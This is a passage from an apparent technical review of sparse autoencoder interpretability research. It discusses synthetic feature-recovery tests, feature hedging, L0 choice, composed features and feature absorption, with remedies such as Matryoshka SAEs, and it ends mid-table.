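A small space makes wrong dictionaries look better on reconstruction and makes features harder to read. Twenty directions chosen without looking at the sample would capture about 20% of the variance in 100 dimensions, while 60 directions would capture only 8% in 768. An SAE does much better than this because it chooses its latents for each sample, but its baseline is still higher in the smaller space. In Choi and colleagues' hardest equal-rate setting, the TopK SAE that learned almost nothing about the directions explained 40% of the variance, while the failed SAEs in 100 dimensions explained 67%.

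The effect on reading features comes from interference. If all strengths are 1, then 20 active features in 100 dimensions shift the dot product with any other feature by about √(20 ÷ 100) = 0.45. Of the 3,180 features that are off in a typical sample, about 40 will have a dot product above 1, the strength of an active feature. Reading features by their dot products with the true directions would therefore produce about twice as many strong false signals as there are active features. With 60 active features in 768 dimensions, the shift is 0.28, and only about two of 12,288 features would be misread this badly. Trained encoders can do better than plain dot products, as TopK's equal-rate result suggests, but they have to learn how.

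SAEs also neglect rare features in larger spaces. Choi and colleagues varied the firing rates in 768 dimensions using a Zipf distribution, in which a feature's rate is proportional to 1 ÷ rank^β. They tried β from 0, which makes all rates equal, to 1. They suggest that SAEs' sensitivity to β and to the number of features may explain why some synthetic studies have reported success and others failure.

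ConSDL succeeded at every β, so unequal rates alone don't make recovery impossible. But the rare features in these data were not very rare. With 12,288 features, β = 1 and 60 active per sample, the rarest should appear roughly once in 2,000 samples, or about 500 times in the million samples. The rarest feature from Korznikov and colleagues' generator would appear about three times in a million samples.

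The choice of threshold affects the counts more than the ranking, and its effect on the counts depends on where the cosines lie. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on a small set of planted features, some of which fired only when others did. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full dictionary at a threshold of 0.95. The median best cosine was typically between 0.5 and 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would have counted most of the features as recovered. TopK still came out well ahead on SynthSAEBench, where the score was an average with no threshold.

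### Unequal rates in other synthetic tests

O'Neill and colleagues repeated their test of 16 features in 8 dimensions with a Zipf distribution of exponent 1, so features higher on the list were both stronger and more likely to be active. The difference in strength compounds the effect of frequency because the saving depends on the square of the strength. If strength also falls as 1 ÷ rank, the last feature is a sixteenth as strong as the first and saves 1/256 as much each time it fires, and it also fires less often.

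The effect on their scores, which are correlations with the true strengths or directions, depended on what the methods already knew:

| What the method knows | Typical score, uniform features | Typical score, Zipf features |
|---|---|---|
| The true strengths of the training samples | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The true dictionary | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The first two rows give the results of the best methods. Unequal rates made the strengths easier to estimate, presumably because a few features account for most of each sample, but also made the dictionary harder to discover, as the frequency argument predicts. Sparse coding still did best when it had to learn everything, but its lead shrank and its training became less stable. The test has only 16 features. It also changes rates and strengths together, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from rarity.

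*Position* (2025) tests SAEs on synthetic features grouped into clusters whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. At an exponent of 2, the number of latents assigned to a cluster grew as its frequency to the power 1.26, so a cluster that appeared twice as often received about 2.4 times as many latents. The SAEs recovered only the most frequent clusters to any meaningful degree.

### Firing rates in real dictionaries

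Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a Zipf distribution by default, arguing that concepts in natural data follow power laws. Measurements on trained SAEs roughly support this. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that firing rates follow an approximate power law in the middle of the range, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, and fall off more steeply among the rarest latents. The average squared activation, p × c², which determines a feature's saving, behaves similarly, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27.

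SAEs trained on images have even more unequal rates. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) fitted power laws to the number of images in which each latent fires and found exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 across seven datasets. Fewer than 2% of the active latents fired in more than half of the images. A latent has many chances to fire in each image, so these rates aren't directly comparable with rates per word.

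The log-uniform rates in the 100-dimensional test differ from these measurements for both rare and frequent features. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the rarer half of 3,200 features would produce 8% of all firings, compared with 0.7% under the log-uniform rates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of words or word fragments, and argues that they are real features. The most frequent feature in the synthetic data fires on only 6% of samples.

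All these measurements describe latents, which may not match the network's features. An SAE that splits common features among several latents and fails to learn rare ones would distort the distribution at both ends. The steep drop among the rarest latents could mean that the network has few rare features, or that it has many and the SAE learned them badly.

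## What happens when features tend to fire together?

Most of the tests above switch each feature on independently. In real text, features are correlated. For example, a passage in legal language is more likely to mention contracts and less likely to mention dragons. Correlated features can still be recovered, but an SAE with fewer latents than there are features can lower its loss by blending them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

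### One latent, two features

Take an SAE with one latent and no bias term. The latent fires exactly when feature 1 does, always with the same size. Feature 2 has the same strength, 1, lies at right angles to feature 1, and joins it in a quarter of those cases. Whenever the latent fires, the activation is d₁ three times out of four and d₁ + d₂ the fourth time. The column with the lowest squared error is the average:

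¾ d₁ + ¼ (d₁ + d₂) = d₁ + 0.25 d₂

A column equal to d₁ has an error of 1 on a quarter of the firings, or 0.25 on average. The blend has an error of 0.06 on three quarters of them and 0.56 on the rest, which averages 0.19. Training therefore moves the column away from the planted feature d₁ even if it starts there.

The blend's cosine with feature 1 is 1/√(1 + 0.25²) = 0.97, so it counts as recovered at any threshold up to 0.95. If feature 2 accompanies feature 1 in half the cases instead of a quarter, the cosine drops to 0.89, which still passes a threshold of 0.8. The latent fires on exactly the samples where feature 1 is active, so its F1 is perfect.

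Mixing in small amounts of many other features can substantially lower a latent's cosine similarity with its own feature. If a latent adds a tenth of each of 100 other features to its own, and all the features are orthogonal, the cosine falls to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

A bias term changes the sum slightly. The best bias is the average activation while the latent is off, and the column then has to supply only the difference. Feature 2's share of the column becomes

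(its rate when feature 1 is on) − (its rate when feature 1 is off)

which is zero for independent features and negative for features that avoid each other. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two planted features in 50 dimensions, and the results follow this pattern:

| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | Rate when 1 is on | Rate when 1 is off | Share by the formula | What the latent learned |
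|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 alone |
| Fires only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A blend at an L1 penalty of 0.001, feature 1 alone at 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the second row, the measured share is slightly higher than the formula predicts because a real encoder also responds to feature 2, which makes the latent larger when both features are on. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best share is 0.24.

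A stronger L1 penalty helped only with positive correlation. In that case, an encoder that responds to feature 2 also makes the latent fire on samples with feature 2 alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. If feature 2 never fires alone, there are no extra firings to discourage. A negative share of feature 2 makes the latent fire less, so the penalty doesn't correct that either. Even in the case the penalty fixed, the formula leaves a share of 0.1, which is easy to miss on a plot because the cosine is 0.995.

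### Enough latents

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under positive and negative correlation, even at the low penalty. So in this toy model, the narrow dictionary causes the blending, and correlation only determines what the blend contains.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why correlation alone does so little harm. Dorrell studies L1 dictionary learning without an encoder and derives a condition that every local optimum must meet. Two features meet it, whatever the angle between them, if while either one is off, the other is sometimes off too and sometimes reaches at least twice its overall average strength. The average includes samples where the feature is off, so it is small for a rare feature. In the positive-correlation toy, feature 2 fires on 12.5% of samples at strength 1, so its average is 0.125,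 and a single sample with feature 2 alone is well above the required 0.25. The condition depends on whether the features ever separate, and hardly at all on their correlation coefficient. Dorrell's small dictionaries blended features only where the condition predicted it, for instance when two features with similar directions were never off together. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't guarantee recovery.

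Some training rules tolerate less co-occurrence. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* tested its rule on 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active at a time. A clear group of well-matched features appeared only when the measure of co-occurrence was below 1/√256, or about 0.06. The dictionary had 2,048 latents, eight per feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the failures above that level.

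### Looking for hedging in Gemma

On a language model, Chanin and colleagues had to test for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text run through Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents, and trained for 250 million more. As a control, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. Their measure, hedging degree, is how far the old latents' columns moved within the space spanned by the 64 new ones, minus the same figure for 64 random directions.

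Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was by far the highest at 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. The measure itself probably produces part of this trend. There is one new latent for every two old ones at a width of 128, but only one for every 1,024 at 65,536, so the average old latent would move less at the larger width even if each new latent disturbed just as many neighbours. The random baseline may also be too low, because columns tend to drift in the parts of the space where activations vary most, and new latents lie in those parts while random directions mostly don't.

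In one case from the study, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS, the style files of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link CSS. Its column had apparently included part of the CSS direction because the two features so often occur together.

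### Too few active latents

An SAE can also have too few latents active on each sample, even when its dictionary is wide enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40% of samples, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly.

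The researchers then set the L0 to 1.8, a fractional value that BatchTopK allows because it counts active latents over a whole batch. The SAE started at the correct dictionary and still drifted away, so a bad starting point couldn't be the cause. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature but none of one another's features. When they made the correlations negative, each of the four latents took on a negative amount of the first feature.

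The reason is much the same as with a single latent. With a budget of 1.8, the SAE must sometimes leave an active feature's latent off. The latents that fire can then partly compensate by including a little of the features that usually occur with their own. Schnass's counterexample, described earlier, showed that a cap below the true number of active features can make a tilted dictionary better than the planted one. The data in that example favoured no particular blend, whereas here the correlations determine the blend.

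A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it mixed some features together but still got many right. At 5, mixing affected every latent, and the frequent ones were worst.

The researchers compared the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 to a correct SAE, built from the planted directions, with the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary did. The correct SAE had no bias, while a trained SAE can learn one, so the bias may account for part of the gap. But the five-feature experiment shows that the dictionary columns also move away from the planted directions.

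Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the one that reconstructs best at a given L0. On these data, they would reject the correct dictionary by this method at every L0 below the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built correlated firing into SynthSAEBench, which has about 34 features active per sample. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on it, all four learned better directions at k = 100 than at k = 20. This is consistent with setting L0 too low doing more harm than setting it too high, but two values of k aren't enough to establish this.

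Raising the L0 later doesn't fully fix a dictionary that began training with too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 2, raised it gradually to the correct 11 over 25,000 training steps, and trained for 5,000 more steps at 11, but many of its latents stayed wrong. An SAE that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. The blended dictionary seems to be a local minimum that training can't easily leave, so it is better to search for the right L0 by starting too high and lowering it.

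### Estimating the right L0

Experimenters know the true L0 for synthetic data but not for language models, so the same paper proposes a proxy that needs only the SAE and its training data.

Suppose only feature 1 is on, at strength 1. A clean column for feature 2 has a dot product of 0 with the activation. A column that has taken on a quarter of feature 1 has a dot product of 0.24. Blended columns therefore respond to samples that have nothing to do with them, and the proxy measures how strongly:

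1. Take a batch of B activations and subtract the SAE's bias from each.
2. Compute the dot product of every activation with every column of the decoder.
3. Sort all these numbers from largest to smallest and read off the one in position n × B.

The user picks n well above any plausible L0, so this number comes from latents that should be off. It should be small if the columns are clean. On the 50-feature data, with n at 12 or 18, it was smallest at the true L0 of 11, rose steeply below that and stayed nearly flat just above it. The average absolute cosine between pairs of columns also worked.

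JumpReLU SAEs, which set their L0 indirectly through a penalty, gave a similar curve. Their L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties, even without the proxy.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values and set n to 16,000. At layer 12, the proxy for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250. At layer 5, the curve had no sharp minimum, but it jumped when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse-probing scores peaked around the same place, both there and in Llama 3.2 1B. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

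It is good evidence that very low L0s are harmful, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. The planted features were all at right angles, so these tests don't show that the proxy finds the true L0 under superposition, where even a perfect column responds a little to unrelated features. Probing can't confirm that the columns are right either, because the SAE with shuffled columns described earlier did as well on probing as the original. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, most of Gemma's dot products were closer to zero than at 200, but a second group was large. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

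### Combinations as features

With hedging, each latent still mostly represents one feature. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) describes a stronger effect, in which a single latent represents a combination of features. Suppose features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together in fixed proportions, feature 3 is rare, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE could learn one feature with each latent, or it could learn feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair, and miss feature 3.

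The second dictionary is sparser. If both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, two separate latents have activations that sum to 2, while one latent pointing along d₁ + d₂ needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Whether this reduction outweighs the loss of feature 3 depends on λ, the weight of the L1 penalty. At λ = 0.1, the second dictionary has the lower loss if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as feature 3, and at λ = 0.3, five times as often is enough. The encoder has to keep latents 1 and 2 off when the pair is present, which it can do with negative weights. Adding more latents may not help, because the SAE can use them to represent the same pair in other proportions.

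Till suggested that this explains some latents Anthropic had found in a language model, such as one for the word "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing. The network might have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and the SAE might have learned a latent for each combination. Till proposed discouraging this by penalising the absolute cosine between pairs of columns, since combinations that share a feature point in similar directions.

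In an early test, one reader added such a penalty to an SAE for a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. Another reader found that latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small were much closer to one another than random directions are. This fits Till's account, but it could also happen if the network gives related concepts similar directions.

Three weeks after Till's post, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on planted features in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used Elhage and colleagues' toy network to compress four inputs into two numbers and then rebuild them. The inputs formed two sets, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Every sample had one x and one y, like an object with one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. The network placed x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of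 the horizontal axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the vertical one.

The SAEs trained on those two numbers mostly learned the diagonals, one for each pair. When x and y always had the same strength, only one of the five SAEs trained at the main setting found any planted direction. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. Changing the learning rate and the penalty by a factor of 100 made little difference. Till's cosine penalty didn't help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four axes. When 75% of the samples had only one active feature, more SAEs found the planted directions, but not reliably.

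### Which features are the true ones?

The post's title presents this as a failure. Commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that an SAE receives only the two numbers and that the experimenters chose the axes. The same points can arise from many pairs of perpendicular directions, so an SAE that returns four directions spanning the data has succeeded. This objection concerns identifiability. Hillar and Sommer's theorem, for example, would need at least four dimensions for two active features, and the data here has only two.

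A second commenter went further and argued that the data favour the diagonals, because they allow smaller latents. This is easy to check. If reconstruction is perfect, the L1 loss depends only on the total size of the latents. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are:

| Data | Total size, planted axes | Total size, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| One x and one y, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
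| One x and one y, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Three quarters with a single feature, the rest as above | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The commenter is right about the first two datasets, but the reason given, that the diagonals are the data's principal directions, isn't quite correct. Both datasets vary equally in every direction, and the diagonals give a lower loss because of the datasets' corners. Anders accepted the criticism of the first dataset.

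In the third dataset, by contrast, the planted axes have the lower loss. By the same calculation, this holds whenever single features make up more than about 22% of samples. An SAE that learned diagonals there had a higher loss than the planted axes and also failed to recover them, so the commenters' defence doesn't apply to it. Till pointed out in the comments that many of the SAEs in the first experiment also fell short of their best possible loss, and wondered whether two dimensions left so few parameters that training got stuck. A plot of learned directions therefore can't distinguish an SAE whose objective doesn't favour the planted dictionary from one that fails to find a planted dictionary its objective does favour.

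Both problems should shrink in larger settings. Two sets of two features give four features and four pairs, but two sets of ten give 20 features and 100 pairs, with each feature appearing in 10% of samples and each pair in only 1%. An SAE with 20 latents can't give every pair its own latent, but it can reconstruct every sample by learning the 20 planted features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to switch to the true features as the sets grew, and reported preliminary signs that bigger dictionaries got stuck less. A reader cited Sharkey and colleagues' near-perfect recovery of 512 features as support. Anders replied that most of those scores are averages over all the features, so they don't show how well the SAEs recovered the correlated ones. Anders also wondered whether the problem would return, even in a very large model, for a few features that almost always appear together and rarely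 with anything else.

A wider dictionary also doesn't always bring an SAE closer to the planted features. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, L1 dictionary learning has an optimal solution with one latent for each data point. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on a sample, a single latent pointing at the sample reconstructs it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. An L1 dictionary can thus be so narrow that it hedges or so wide that it learns combinations of features, and when features fire at unequal rates it may do both at once.

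Anders gave a practical reason for calling the result a failure. People use SAEs to find the features a network uses. If "the" is one of those features, but an SAE returns separate features for "the" in context A, "the" in context B and so on, it is unclear how anyone would recover the single "the" feature. A later post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), describes a more general version of this problem. Even if activations split neatly into two independent parts, the activations alone don't show whether the network uses those parts or combinations of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues also doubt that SAEs trained on language models find a unique and complete list of basic features.

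In Anders and colleagues' toy model, the planted features do have support outside the activations, from the network's output stage. This stage rebuilds x₁ by reading the activation along x₁'s own direction, so moving the activation along a diagonal changes an x and a y together. Till's definition of a true feature requires a causal role of this kind, along with a specific meaning and no simpler parts. An SAE, however, has no access to the output stage. Most of the synthetic data in this field has no output stage at all, because the experimenter adds up the directions and no network reads the result, so the planted features are true only in the sense that they generated the data.

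## What happens when features form hierarchies?

Some features occur only alongside others. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. This extreme form of co-firing lets an SAE activate fewer latents than it could if the features were independent.

Suppose a parent feature p fires on 20% of samples, and its child c fires on a quarter of those and never without it. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE could represent them with the planted directions, or it could use one latent for "parent without child" and another for "parent plus child":

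| Sample | Share of samples | Latents on, planted code | Latents on, alternative code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per sample | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both codes reconstruct every sample perfectly, so adding a sparsity term to the loss favours the alternative. The alternative's first column is exactly p, and its second lies halfway between p and c, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Its MMCS is therefore (1 + 0.71) ÷ 2 = 0.85, but the latent that points along p is inactive in a quarter of the samples where the parent occurs.

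If the child were twice as strong as the parent, the second column would have a cosine of 0.89 with the child. MMCS would rise to 0.95, and both features would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.8. The parent's latent would still miss the same quarter of the parent's occurrences. Only a score that compares when latents and features fire, such as recall, would detect these misses.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this pattern feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

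### Absorption on planted features

Their test used four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, all of strength 1, and an L1 SAE with four latents. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was on, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

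They also proved that the loss falls steadily along a path from the planted code to the absorbing one. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the parent's latent has the encoder row p − δc and the child's latent has the column c + δp. When both features are on, the parent's latent is 1 − δ and the child's column supplies the missing δ, so the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. In the example above, the total size of the latents is 0.25 − 0.05δ. An SAE that starts with the right dictionary can therefore move to absorption without its reconstruction ever getting worse. The child's column grows longer than 1 along this path, which most SAEs don't allow. If every column is kept at length 1, the total still falls steadily, reaching 0.22 at δ = 1.

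The proof compares only dictionaries along that path. Plascencia cites a stronger result from MAIS, a research agenda on the geometry of superposition. For two nested features and an L1 objective without an encoder, the best dictionary overall has one column along the parent direction and one along the joint direction.

Real features vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the test with a parent whose strength varied around 1:

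| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's column contains a fixed amount of the parent, about 0.78 for a child of strength 1. When the parent is stronger than that, the parent's latent supplies the rest. The researchers call this partial absorption. A weaker form appeared when the child fired without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent was then 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were active.

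Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features with a budget of two latents per sample. On average, 2.14 features were active per sample, so the planted code exceeded the budget, while the absorbing code needed only 1.9 latents. With a budget above 2.14, both codes would have reconstructed the data perfectly. The experiment shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but not that it occurs when the budget is large enough for the planted code.

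### "Starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence in language models using spelling, where the right answers are known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the activations at that word. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, for matching latents.

One SAE had a latent that fired on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing this latent changed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other. When the researchers first removed the S direction from its column,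 zeroing the latent had almost no effect, so the model was using that component.

This case would barely lower a direction score. A column that perfectly copies a "short" feature except for a cosine of 0.12 with the S direction would still have a cosine of 0.99 with the "short" feature.

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers took words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its column pointed at least slightly along the probe. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, whereas hedging is worst in narrow ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer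 17, by which point the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation alone, as a remedy for absorption. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss adds up

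‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

over several values of m, up to the full dictionary.

Suppose the worked example uses m = 1 and m = 2. With the planted directions, the first latent alone misses the child on 5% of samples, for an average error of 0.05. With the absorbing code, the first latent is inactive on those samples and misses both features, so the error is 0.10. The two codes are equally good at m = 2, so absorption now increases the total error, and the objective favors it only if the reduction in the sparsity term outweighs that increase.

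But the planted directions don't minimise this loss either. If the first latent has the same size whenever it fires and there is no bias term, the error is lowest when the first column is p plus a seventh of c. This is hedging, and it happens because the first group is a very narrow dictionary. Chanin and colleagues conclude in their paper on hedging that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and that adjusting the weight of each level improves the balance but removes neither problem.

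Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on a known tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with 20 latents. A child could fire only if its parent did, and an active feature always had the same strength. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree, apart from small overlaps between learned directions and other features, which fits the calculation above.

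The test was easier for the method because there was no superposition to untangle and because the researchers tuned the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity to the true average of 1.23 active features. Absorption uses fewer latents than that, so an SAE tuned to the true number gains little from it. The paper lists this tuning among the Matryoshka SAE's own components, so it may account for part of the difference.

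The improvement carried over to a language model. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

### Choosing latents one after another

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with matching pursuit, a simpler form of the greedy method used in K-SVD:

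1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the column with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Give that latent the value of the dot product, and subtract its contribution.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the column just chosen. This suits a hierarchy in which each parent's direction is orthogonal to its children's, because removing the parent leaves the child intact. The directions of siblings may still overlap.

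The method alone does not rule out absorption. For the sample p + c in the worked example, the absorbing dictionary's joint column has the largest dot product and reconstructs the sample in one step, while the planted dictionary takes two. If the encoder has two steps, both reconstruct it perfectly. The planted dictionary does better only when the strengths vary, because the joint column then leaves a remainder that the parent's column can't always remove.

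Costa and colleagues planted 20 features, 11 of them parents, three of which had three children each. They made every parent orthogonal to every child and varied the overlap between features on the same level. They compared the cosines between learned features, within and across levels, with the planted ones. At low overlap, standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative cosines. Only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the structure both within and across levels. At high overlap it degraded too, eventually keeping the levels apart but distorting the overlap within them.

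Hedging could explain the Matryoshka SAE's negative cosines. Suppose a parent's column includes a tenth of each of its three children's directions. When the first child is the only one on, its latent has to add nine tenths of its own direction and subtract a tenth of each of the other two. The children's columns then have cosines of about −0.2 with one another, although the planted directions are orthogonal.

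### Building the tree into the SAE

The third remedy makes the hierarchy explicit. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in layers, and each latent below the top layer can have a parent in an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires. The loss is nested as in a Matryoshka SAE, with each layer's reconstruction added to those of the layers before it. During training, the algorithm periodically takes latents that have stopped firing and reassigns them to parents with large remaining errors.

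A latent can fire only when its parent in the tree fires. This prevents absorption if the tree places the "parent plus child" latent under the parent feature's latent, because the joint latent then can't fire while the parent feature's latent is off. If the joint latent has no parent in the tree, it can still absorb the parent feature.

Cao and colleagues evaluated Tree SAE on GPT-2 small but not on planted features. Tree SAE's absorption rate was about as low as a Matryoshka SAE's, and it reconstructed activations better, but it had more dead latents than other designs.

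Cao and colleagues also show that co-firing alone is a poor test of hierarchy. One latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of words and word fragments, so almost any specific latent looked like its child. Another latent responded to times of day and the week but fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for political words look like its child. They therefore also require that the columns of both latents be among the five closest to a probe for the child's concept. Tree SAE found the most pairs that met both conditions, but the researchers chose its firing rule and loss to encourage these conditions, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem.

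### When is it cheaper to drop the children?

In the worked example, absorption is favourable at any positive sparsity penalty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different trade-off, which has a threshold. Their generator has a shared direction v and K children, where child i has the direction v + αrᵢ. The r's are orthogonal to v and to one another, and α sets how far each child departs from the shared direction. Each child fires independently. If k children are on, the activation is

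x = k v + α × (sum of their r's)

An SAE can represent this sample with k child latents, with no error and a penalty of λ for each. Or it can use one latent along v, which costs only λ but loses everything specific to the children, an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α² k ÷ (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25 and three children on, the threshold is 0.375. If only one child is on, a single child latent is always better, so there is no threshold.

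Zhang and colleagues report that this boundary matched all 30 settings they tried, with errors of at most 5%. That check computed the losses of the two codes on generated samples and trained no SAEs, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for the whole range. A more informative test trained TopK SAEs, which matched the predicted crossover to within one step of the latent budget in 12 of 16 settings. All four misses came from families of 16 children, where the SAEs learned the shared direction together with some of the r's. The formula doesn't apply directly to TopK, which has a budget and no penalty.

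The formula also doesn't predict when a "starts with S" latent will skip "short". In HiPACE's version of absorption, the general direction survives and the children disappear, which makes the reconstruction worse, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' version the general latent develops gaps and the reconstruction stays perfect. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, and it explains an apparent contradiction about Matryoshka SAEs. By their argument, if the first latent of a Matryoshka SAE settles on v, the threshold falls to α² (0.25 in the example), so the SAE would lose the children at a lower penalty than a standard SAE, even though its parent latents have fewer gaps.

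Their first test on a real network failed. For families of nouns such as fruit and its kinds, they had preregistered a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and how consistently one latent dominated a family in SAEs for Pythia-160M. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to the number of children in each family. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's columns match a family's shared direction and its individual children. On held-out families, this measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, as the theory predicts, and randomly regrouped families did not reproduce them. But the estimated threshold uses the size of the family instead of the number of children active at once. A word in ordinary text presumably names one fruit at a time, and the theory has no threshold in that case.

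### Neither recovery nor absorption

Plascencia's study was meant to map when nested features merge, but its SAEs missed the planted directions despite reconstructing well. The data contained 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, from none to all, the second feature (the child) could fire only when the first (the parent) did. Children fired on 1 in 1,024 samples, and all other features fired on 1 in 32. Feature strengths ranged from 1 to 2. The SAEs were standard L1 SAEs with 128, 256 or 512 latents.

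The expected outcomes were recovery and merging, where one latent blends two features as in the absorbing code. Plascencia saw neither in 200 runs, nor in 3,300 more that used a faster training procedure and covered every combination of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing. Across all settings, at most 4.6% of features were matched with no nesting and at most 4.5% with full nesting.

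The earlier toy experiments had a much easier setting:

| Study | Features | Dimensions | Latents | Active features per sample | Result for a standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 4 | 50 | 4 | 0.4 | Absorption |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.2 | Absorption |
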